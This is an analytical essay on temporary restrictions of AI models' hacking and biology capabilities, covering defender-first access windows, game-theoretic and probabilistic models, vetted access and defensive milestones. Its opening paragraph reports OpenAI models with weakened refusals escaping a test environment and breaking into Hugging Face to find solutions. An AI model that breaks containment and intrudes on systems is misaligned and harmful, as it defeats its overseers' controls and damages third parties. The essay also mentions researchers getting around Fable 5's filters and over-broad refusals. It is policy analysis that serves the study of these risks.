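Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had deliberately reduced the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and was testing them on a set of hacking problems. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. The attackers therefore had some of the most advanced capabilities and few safeguards, while the safeguards on commercial models obstructed Hugging Face.

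Opponents of restrictions quickly took up the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had impaired defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business is built around open models. An opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis credits the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with defusing the danger. But in Hugging Face's own account, the model analysed the logs, and the company fixed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines.

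Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It did not say how much time the refusals had cost. It was also able to switch to an open model, and one several months behind the best was good enough for reading logs. A small hospital would be unlikely to have the hardware or staff to do the same in the middle of an attack. And a defender who needs to find flaws that only the newest models can detect has no open substitute. Still, the case is direct evidence that a limit can affect defenders too, and the open release that Hugging Face relied on is of the kind that also shortens attackers' delay.

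Some of the burden on defenders is intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its filters deliberately block some requests the company knows are probably harmless, so that anyone who gets around a filter will often reach only harmless tasks. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, Anthropic added a filter that stops their method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

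In that instance the filter probably delayed attackers very little. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Attackers could use those models instead, while ordinary programmers had more of their requests refused. Extra refusals are easier to justify when they guard against complex attacks that only the strongest models can carry out. They can also become less common as filters improve. For example, Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they block far fewer harmless requests.

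Government limits can do more damage because they may cut off a model altogether. In June 2026, as security leaders protested against restrictions on Anthropic's models, Ferren warned that the government risked wasting a brief opportunity to fix American networks. Ferren would give AI tools to as many defenders as possible even if some attackers got them too. This assumes that the tools give defenders an advantage, but many small organisations have yet to gain one.

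### Whether vetted access solves the problem

Vetted access is the obvious remedy for the problem Hugging Face faced, because a provider that knows who is asking can allow an incident investigator to do things it forbids to strangers. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

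This probably works for large technology firms, which are easy to identify and have security teams that can apply in advance. It works less well for an organisation that does not think about access until an intruder is already in its systems. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a single weekend, so a week-long approval process would have been too slow to help. Providers could set up emergency approval, but attackers would then pose as victims. Slow approval could lead to the situation Commey warns of, in which attackers find a substitute before ordinary defenders get access. Price can also exclude defenders. Ferren expects AI companies with shareholders to find it harder to subsidise access, and wants the government to pay where they will not.

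Vetting also leaves the problem of confidentiality unsolved. Hugging Face's log referred to stolen credentials, and running the model in-house kept these and the attacker's data within the company. The company now advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A hosted model cannot meet that need, so defenders who follow the advice will generally have to accept an open-weight model some months behind the best.

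## Calculating how long to give defenders a head start

Vetting determines who gets a restricted model early, but someone also has to decide how long those defenders should have it to themselves. Security researchers faced a similar decision about individual software flaws long before AI could find them. Someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

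### The deadline for publishing a software flaw

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a body acting in the public interest should wait before publishing a software flaw, given that the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. If the body publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before any patch exists. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because its customers bear most of the damage, and attackers may meanwhile find the flaw themselves. It is therefore best to publish after a limited delay.

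Suppose a flaw does $1 million of damage a day while it is secret and $10 million a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor can finish a patch in 50 days if it hurries but would otherwise take 120. Publishing the flaw immediately costs $500 million, because it is public for the 50 days before the patch is ready. Never publishing it costs $120 million, because the vendor has no reason to hurry. Setting a 50-day deadline for publication costs $50 million, because the vendor hurries and the flaw stays secret until the patch is ready.

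In the 2008 model, too, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to push the vendor to patch sooner. Giving the vendor more time also does not always produce a better patch.

The arrangement protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw during the quiet period. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people used to rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Mosk notes that older models of disclosure treat the chance of finding a flaw as fixed, whereas a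 better AI model raises it for whoever has access. Defenders may no longer get much of a head start from keeping one flaw quiet, but they could still get one from having the better model first.

### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* gives the AI developer the role that the public body had in 2008. The developer chooses a window, W, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at the same time. The developer can also impose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both.

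The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw, with two steps for the attacker (find and exploit) and four for the defender (find, patch, test and ship). Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per round, and a round represents a week. Five rates describe what an AI model contributes:

- the chance of finding a flaw in one round, which is the same for both sides
- the chance of writing a working exploit
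- the chance of turning a released patch into an exploit
- the chance of writing a patch
- the chance that testing succeeds.

Shipping a finished patch always takes exactly one round.

An attacker with an exploit can use it every week. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users install it. The paper sets the installation rate at 11% of users a week, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw, so everyone has installed a patch nine weeks after it ships.

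Backward induction solves such a game from the end. In the last of its 48 weeks, the best moves are easy to find because nothing follows them. Once every possible position in week 48 has a value, the same method gives the best moves and values for week 47, and so on back to the start. Because the two sides move simultaneously, the solution at each step is a pair of strategies, possibly random ones, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own.

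The developer repeats this calculation for every window from 0 to 48 weeks and for the embargo, and picks the option with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − c × weeks the attacker goes without the model

The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage it suffers, minus a small penalty for each action it takes. The constant c is the loss from delaying release by one week.

### Working through the race for one flaw

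A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. In general the average is 1 divided by the rate, so the expected length of the whole race is the sum of these averages. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper uses rates of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have the model:

- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
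- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The same sum for the paper's other models gives the following averages, in weeks.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
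| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender ships the patch three weeks sooner and the attacker finishes the exploit more than four and a half weeks sooner, so the attacker's lead doubles to about three weeks. When only the defender switches, the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

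*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but its rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With the two oldest models, the defender ships first on average despite the extra steps, because writing an exploit with GPT-4o takes 25 weeks. The attacker pulls ahead only as models become good at writing exploits. This opened an offense-dominance window somewhere between o4-mini and Opus 4.5, and a model with a different mix of skills could narrow it again.

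The averages also don't show how much each race depends on luck. When both sides have Mythos Preview, these rates imply that the patch ships before the exploit is ready in about a quarter of races. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6 throughout, the share rises to about half, so the attacker still finishes first nearly as often as the defender.

Even a defender who wins the race needs more time, because users take nine weeks to install the patch. Finding, fixing and installing take about 19 weeks in all, and no AI model in the game shortens the last nine. Getting users to install patches faster could reduce the need for a longer window.

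When there are two flaws, each side has to divide its attention, and the race takes longer. The paper's best window for this case is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is a week's damage from an exploit that no user has patched against. With c at 0.05, the 24-week delay causes a loss of 1.2 units.

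In the game, restricting access helps only by giving the defender a better model than the attacker. If both sides always have the same model, moving them from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but slightly improves the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. An embargo on both sides denies defenders the new model's help and still causes losses from delay.

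### How far to trust the 168 days

The paper had to assume how much is lost with each week of delay, because no public data measure it. It tried a range of values and chose 0.05 because that lay within the band where an intermediate window is best. For the Mythos Preview release, some window remained best at every value the paper examined, but the best window became shorter as the assumed loss rose. The results therefore support giving defenders some head start more strongly than they support the specific length of 168 days.

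The assumed cost of delay is also hard to relate to real harms. At 0.05, delaying a model for 20 weeks counts as much as one week of attacks through a single unpatched flaw. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research might do far more harm than that. But attacks might also do more harm than the game can represent, because Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws and the game can handle no more than three.

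Nobody has measured the five rates either. The paper got them by having the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To test how much the rates matter, the paper drew 150 random sets for each of four successive releases, basing the spread on how far the panellists disagreed. A defender-first window was best in 80 to 95% of draws. These runs used one flaw, and for the Mythos Preview release the median best window was 12 weeks, half the headline figure. For the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the best window ranged from two to 15 weeks across the middle 80% of draws.

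The 80–95% figure is how often a window wins in this game, at one delay cost, when the rates vary about as much as five versions of the same language model disagree about them. It is not the probability that a window is the right policy. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how quickly vendors test patches, all five panellists probably share the error.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this kind of panel on three hacking benchmarks. The panels' estimates of AI agents' scores correlated strongly with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98), but the ranges that panellists considered plausible contained the real score in only 39 to 80% of cases. The panels also had the scores of similar agents to work from, whereas no dataset records how often a vendor with Mythos Preview finishes a patch within a week.

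Repair records suggest that the game's rates for the defender are too optimistic for many vendors. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview writes, tests and ships a patch about 49 days after finding the flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If the repair takes 105 days, the defender ships after about 18 weeks, more than six weeks after an attacker who has only Opus 4.6 finishes, so the head start no longer puts the defender ahead.

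Some of those vendors may be taking longer than they need because the initiative allows them 120 days. In 2026, Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws from outside reports, and 16 to 26 days for the reports that credited an AI system. The game is too pessimistic for a team that works this quickly.

The game also keeps the attacker on Opus 4.6 until the window closes. In August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai released GLM 5.3 with open weights. In Anthropic's comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. One benchmark does not establish that the models are equal overall, but for that kind of attack, anyone able to run GLM 5.3 had an equivalent of Mythos Preview several weeks before a 168-day window would have closed.

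### When attackers can find a substitute

Commey models this possibility. In the model, sophisticated attackers and excluded defenders under a limit each find a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for the attackers, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for the defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years.

If s is a group's substitution rate and r is the discount rate, the group's expected discounted time with the capability is s / (r(s + r)). With r at 0.35 a year, attackers get about 2.1 discounted years and defenders about 1.9. The expression increases with s, so a limit gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

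That result does not make open release the better policy, because releasing the model after a year under the limit would most help opportunists, who have few substitutes. The excluded defenders would gain less, because they have a 50% chance of already having a substitute by then. Sophisticated attackers would gain least, because their chance is 61%.

For a defender-first window, Commey calculates the chance that protection is in place before attackers have a substitute or the public has the model:

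m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the attackers' yearly substitution rate, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that deployment comes before substitution if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two happens before the window closes.

With m = 2.5, s = 0.95 and a one-year window, the fraction is 0.72 and the bracket is 0.97, which gives a chance of about 0.70. With m = 0.5 and s = 4, the same window gives a chance of only about 0.11, and even a permanent window would not raise it for these slower defenders. In the first case, a window of 168 days gives 0.58, a year gives 0.70 and two years give 0.72. Most of the benefit comes early, and after that only quicker defenders or slower attackers would raise the chance much.

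Commey's rates are illustrations, but we can replace them with rough estimates from the records that Lbath and colleagues collected. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed ones about eight months later, which corresponds to s = 1.5. A four-month lag, as with GLM 5.3, corresponds to s = 3. On the defenders' side, developers fixed 71% of reports within 90 days when they came from OSS-Fuzz, a bug-finding service that projects build into their own workflow, which corresponds to an m of about 5. For Syzbot, an automated tester that reports Linux bugs in bulk, the share was 26%, or an m of about 1.2.

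| Defenders' deployment rate (m) | Attackers' substitution rate (s) | Chance of a head start in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.28 |

These substitutions are crude. A fix protects nobody until users install it, so the values of m are too favorable to defenders. Attackers may also steal a model before an open one exists, or lack the hardware to run the open one after its release. Kimi K3's developer, for instance, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The formula also treats a substitute as equally likely to appear on any day. If open models instead reliably followed after eight months, defenders with m = 2.5 would have that time before a substitute appeared, and their chance in a one-year window would be 0.81 instead of 0.61.

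Recent experience with bulk reports suggests that many maintainers belong near the bottom of the table. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm reviewed them, and 5% of the 3,216 that it sent directly. Many of those reports were probably recent, so these percentages may still rise.

### Which policy wins, and under what assumptions

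A head start is only one consideration in Commey's full comparison. The model also includes the everyday benefits of access, misuse by opportunists, the harm that safeguards do to legitimate work, and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. It compares controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with either safeguards or minimal restrictions.

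At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, barely ahead of immediate safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459. Commey advises against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey tested how much the result depends on the baseline by varying thirteen inputs together, in 2,048 combinations, and then repeated the test with wider ranges.

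| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time. The shares therefore depend heavily on which values the analyst chooses to include, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Nearly a fifth of the defender-first wins under the reference ranges are close to ties.

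The comparison is more useful for showing that the choice depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access comes out ahead 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most. It comes out ahead 25.3% of the time where substitution is slowest and 12.9% where it is fastest. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore consider how much harm unskilled users could do with it, as well as how soon skilled ones will get it elsewhere. If a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, a limit might be justified even if every hostile government already had an equivalent.

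### Why the two models disagree

A defender-first window is the best option at least 80% of the time in *The Oracle's Gambit* but under a third of the time in Commey's comparison. The two figures are compatible because *The Oracle's Gambit* compares the window with immediate release to everyone and an embargo that helps nobody, and varies only the five capability rates. Commey includes more attractive alternatives and also varies the costs and benefits.

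The models are closer on how fast defenders work. Commey's baseline defenders take an average of 146 days to deploy protection, and in the game it takes about 134 days to find a flaw, ship the patch and get it installed. The models differ much more in how they treat attackers. The game has one attacker, who cannot get the new model early, so it probably overstates the value of a long window. Commey allows for substitutes and separates opportunists from professionals, but treats finding, patching and installing as a single random event, which leaves out the risk that a released patch shows attackers how to exploit the flaw.

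The game also assumes that one defender looks after every flaw, whereas Commey's chosen defenders have a little under half the reach that all defenders would have after open release, which lowers the value of giving them the model first. Both analyses cover only one release, although a newer model may arrive before the window closes.

After Project Glasswing, Anthropic sold the public a hosted model with safeguards. Neither the game nor Commey's model includes this kind of release. In the game, attackers get the AI's full abilities when the window ends, and in Commey's model anyone can download the weights. If hosted safeguards keep working, ending a window is less dangerous than either analysis implies, and the window could be shorter.

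Both calculations also leave out the main insight of the 2008 research, that a deadline changes how fast people work. In both, defenders patch at the same speed whether they have three months or two years, but real companies may put off repairs if they expect an extension. The best window could then be shorter than either calculation gives, provided that defenders believe the deadline will hold.

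### The developer's interest and society's

In the game, the developer weighs all the damage the defender suffers against its own cost of delay. The paper acknowledges that the developer may therefore choose a shorter window than is best for society. Commey also describes the opposite error, in which a developer restricts access too much because it profits from subscriptions, usage data and dependent customers.

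Suppose that one more month of restricted access would prevent $100 million of damage and cost the public $40 million in lost use of the model. Society would gain $60 million by waiting. But a developer that would pay for only a tenth of the damage, or $10 million, and could earn an extra $20 million by opening sales does better to release the model now. If the restricted customers would instead pay $20 million more than the public, the developer does better to wait, even after waiting no longer prevents any damage.

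In Arora, Telang and Xu's analysis, a public body sets the vendor's deadline. An AI developer that restricts access to its model sets its own deadline and can extend it.

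## How to tell when defences have caught up

A developer that can extend its own deadline needs a way to judge whether to do so. The argument's fourth premise is that people can recognise when an offense-dominance window has ended. Tests of an AI model can show that a window has opened, because they measure what an attacker could do with the model, but they cannot show that it has closed. A model that can write an attack in half an hour today will still be able to do so next year, though its targets may no longer have the flaw that the attack exploits. Evidence that the window has closed therefore has to come from the state of defences and the harm that attackers still manage to do.

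### Tests that show a window has opened

Developers can test a model's hacking skill before they release it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already published flaw in the core of Windows. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes are also partly evidence of a model's skill. Anthropic notes that Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, so the number reflects both a better model and a safer browser. These tests can exaggerate the danger, since a benchmark has no security team watching for intruders,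 or understate it if the testers do not bring out the model's full ability.

In biology, the closest equivalent is a trial of how much AI helps people with no training. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or ordinary internet access. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic code. The two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale of prior experience.

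AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks, with about 5% of the AI group finishing against about 7% of the internet group. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were out of date when the results appeared in February 2026.

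AI does help novices with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it did not help with long written questions about virology. A developer relying on the computer tests would conclude that a window of attacker advantage had opened, but the laboratory trial shows little sign of one. The trial is closer to what an attacker has to do, but it takes months, so its results always describe an older model.

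### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures, which fall from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch's release.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, measures the time from a flaw's entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, to the first evidence of an attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026.

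Both firms find that the time is shrinking, but their figures for 2025 are about four months apart. One reason is that VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the full version of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 had been public for more than a year.

VulnCheck's median could also fall without attackers getting faster. When researchers publish far more flaws, new ones make up a larger share of those available to attackers, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in VulnCheck's earlier figures.

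Defenders have to plan for flaws that are exploited quickly. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's analysts saw one group exploit a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's software within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups within a week. Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, so the number of exploits posted online is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

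### Time to patch, and who installs the patch

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and an average taken so early leaves out the slow repairs. Suppose maintainers fix 14 of 100 flaws in two weeks and the other 86 in six months. The average time to patch is two weeks if measured after one month, but more than five months once every flaw is fixed. Anthropic's two-week average therefore doesn't establish that patching was faster than the 63-day industry average in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

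A patch may also fail to fix the flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six hard cases are not typical, but if a milestone were based on the number of patches released, many of these failures would count as progress.

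Users then have to install the patch, which is the hardest step to observe. Anthropic (2026) counts patched flaws but warns that users may not have installed the patches widely. VulnCheck and others scan the internet for machines that still run vulnerable software, but they cannot see machines inside private networks, such as a hospital's. Some people seem never to patch. According to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, decoy computers recorded attackers trying a 2017 flaw in the programming tool PHPUnit in the first week of September 2026. Trying an old flaw takes almost no effort, but attackers would have little reason to do it if everyone had installed the fix.

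*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Someone could check the agencies against that deadline, but the directive does not apply to private hospitals or small companies, where patching is likely to be slowest.

### Flaws found against flaws fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The public cannot see how many of these the partners have fixed in their own products, because Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source software.

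Even there, the share of flaws fixed depends on how fixes are counted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which means about 4% had been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 of 5,087 flaws as patched, or 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck used only the entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure is the better guide to the state of defences, since a patch protects users whether or not the maintainer replied.

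VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings to get a rate of 0.6%. That comparison is too harsh, because most of these findings are candidates that no person has reviewed. Outside firms had examined 6,376 and judged 94% of them to be real. But that percentage is generous, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

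Severity ratings are just as uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A milestone that required maintainers to fix all serious flaws would therefore cover far more flaws under Claude's ratings than under the maintainers' own.

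The share of known flaws that have been fixed can also mislead because it can fall when defenders search harder, and better record-keeping would not solve this. If defenders have fixed 80 of 100 known flaws, the share is 80%. If a new search then finds 1,000 more and they fix 500, the software is safer but the share drops to 53%. They could raise the share again by stopping the search and fixing only the flaws they already know about.

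Letting the restricted model search the same software again after the repairs would be more informative. Anthropic's later scan of curl was roughly this kind of test. By early November the maintainers had confirmed only low-severity vulnerabilities, which is encouraging, although VulnCheck notes that they had not yet assessed some of the reports. If a stronger model also finds little, that is better evidence that serious flaws are running out.

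### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the CVE list for 2026. Another count, a day later, was 97,664. Both are about double the 48,150 for all of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the 2026 flaws, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen mostly because more flaws are being published, so the fall doesn't show that defenders are gaining. If researchers publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves even though nobody is safer. Part of the growth in published flaws comes from a change in who may issue CVE numbers, which is why Zero Day Clock never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

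The number of exploited flaws is a more useful measure than the share of flaws that are exploited, and it has been rising. Garrity found that it grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, and concluded in July that the effect of AI had been "real but modest". VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in that half-year and 1,363 for the year by 13 November. If it counted both the same way, the rate rose from about 80 a month in the first half to almost 200 a month afterwards. The exploited share stayed near 1.4%, so anyone who tied a limit to it would have seen no change.

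Better detection may explain some of the rise. Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Google's analysts think attackers are mainly using AI to exploit flaws that vendors have already published and patched. If so, defenders' main problem is installing patches quickly.

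So far, attackers have not favoured the flaws that AI finds. By mid-2026, they had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI-assisted discovery. But Garrity cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published. About 30% of newly exploited flaws have been public for over a year, so a temporary limit with a 24-week window would end long before anyone could make a final count of the exploited flaws published during that window.

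### Measuring biological defences

Test orders are a better measure of DNA screening than the share of orders that suppliers check, because an attacker can choose the supplier. Even if companies with 95% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can order from one of the others. An inspector could send disguised requests for parts of dangerous viruses to a random selection of suppliers, including small and foreign ones, and count how many ship them.

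Detection time is the gap between the first infection and the alarm. Investigators can usually estimate it only after an outbreak, and even then they may never identify the first patient. Health agencies can estimate part of it beforehand. For instance, they can use seasonal viruses to work out how many people in a city must be infected before wastewater sampling detects the virus. A programme that covers a few large airports may do well on such a test and still miss an outbreak that starts in a rural area.

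The latest full-scale measurement of vaccine development is from 2020, when it took eleven months, but the goal is 100 days. Governments can rehearse the design and the first production runs, but without an outbreak they cannot show how fast a large trial would go. A good result for one family of viruses may also not carry over to another. So even if vaccine development could now meet the 100-day goal, nobody could confirm it today.

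### Why quiet periods and good averages can mislead

Some attacks go unnoticed. The decoy computers that supply part of Zero Day Clock's data have recorded attempts on only a quarter of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple's products. The Next Web reports that Google stopped criminals before a planned mass attack, after discovering that they had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. If an intelligence agency used such a flaw against a few chosen targets, the attack would be much less likely to appear in the figures.

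Progress against rare catastrophes is even harder to measure, because even perfect records would show no trend. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is the same every year, and ten years pass without one. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only annual chances above 26%. Ruling out an annual chance above 1% would take about 300 years without one. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether biological defences have caught up from the absence of AI-assisted pandemics, so the evidence has to come from tests of the defences themselves.

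Averages can conceal the organisations that are most at risk. If 95 hospitals install urgent patches in five days and another five take 300 days, the median is five days and the mean is about 20. Either figure would look good in a report to a regulator, but attackers would have most of a year to exploit the unpatched flaws in the slow five. A milestone for critical services should set a standard for the slowest tenth of organisations.

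Any measure also becomes less reliable once a decision depends on it. A developer that wants to open sales could report only the flaws that are easy to fix, and one that profits from exclusive access could keep adding minor flaws to the backlog. Totals can also change a lot without manipulation. In November 2026, three of Anthropic's published totals fell because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. It would help to set the definitions before the limit starts and to have someone other than the developer certify the result.

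### Which milestones people could check today

The thresholds below are only examples. The repeat search and the break-in tests measure defences most directly, but neither covers everyone a limit is supposed to protect.

| Candidate milestone | Can anyone check it today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted model searches a fixed list of repaired programs again and finds no serious flaws | Yes, for open-source software | Leaves out other software and users who have not installed the patches |
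| Maintainers have fixed 90% of confirmed serious flaws within 90 days of the report | Partly, since Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source software | Counts faulty patches as fixes |
| 95% of internet-facing machines run the patched version after 30 days | Partly, by scanning | Misses private networks |
| The slowest tenth of hospitals and utilities install urgent patches within 30 days | No, unless regulators require them to report | Depends on honest reporting |
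| Testers with the restricted model fail to break into 90% of a random sample of company networks | Only on a small scale, because owners must consent | Volunteers may have better defences than most |
| The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication falls for a full year | Yes, in VulnCheck's data | Misses unseen attacks and takes longer than many proposed windows |
| Attackers exploit less than 1% of published flaws | Yes | Falls when researchers publish more harmless flaws |
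| Novices with the newest AI do no better in a laboratory than novices without it | Yes, over several months | Shows whether a window has opened, and only for an older model |
| DNA suppliers refuse 99% of disguised test orders | Partly, by placing such orders | Misses DNA made on benchtop machines |
| Monitoring detects a new virus within two weeks of the first infection | Only in part, through exercises | Depends on where the outbreak starts |
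| A vaccine is ready within 100 days | No, because only a real outbreak tests every step | Success against one virus may not carry over to others |

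## The restrictions of 2026 and how they ended

The first well-known temporary limit on a language model ended without a defensive milestone. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the second-smallest version in May, the next in August and the largest in November.

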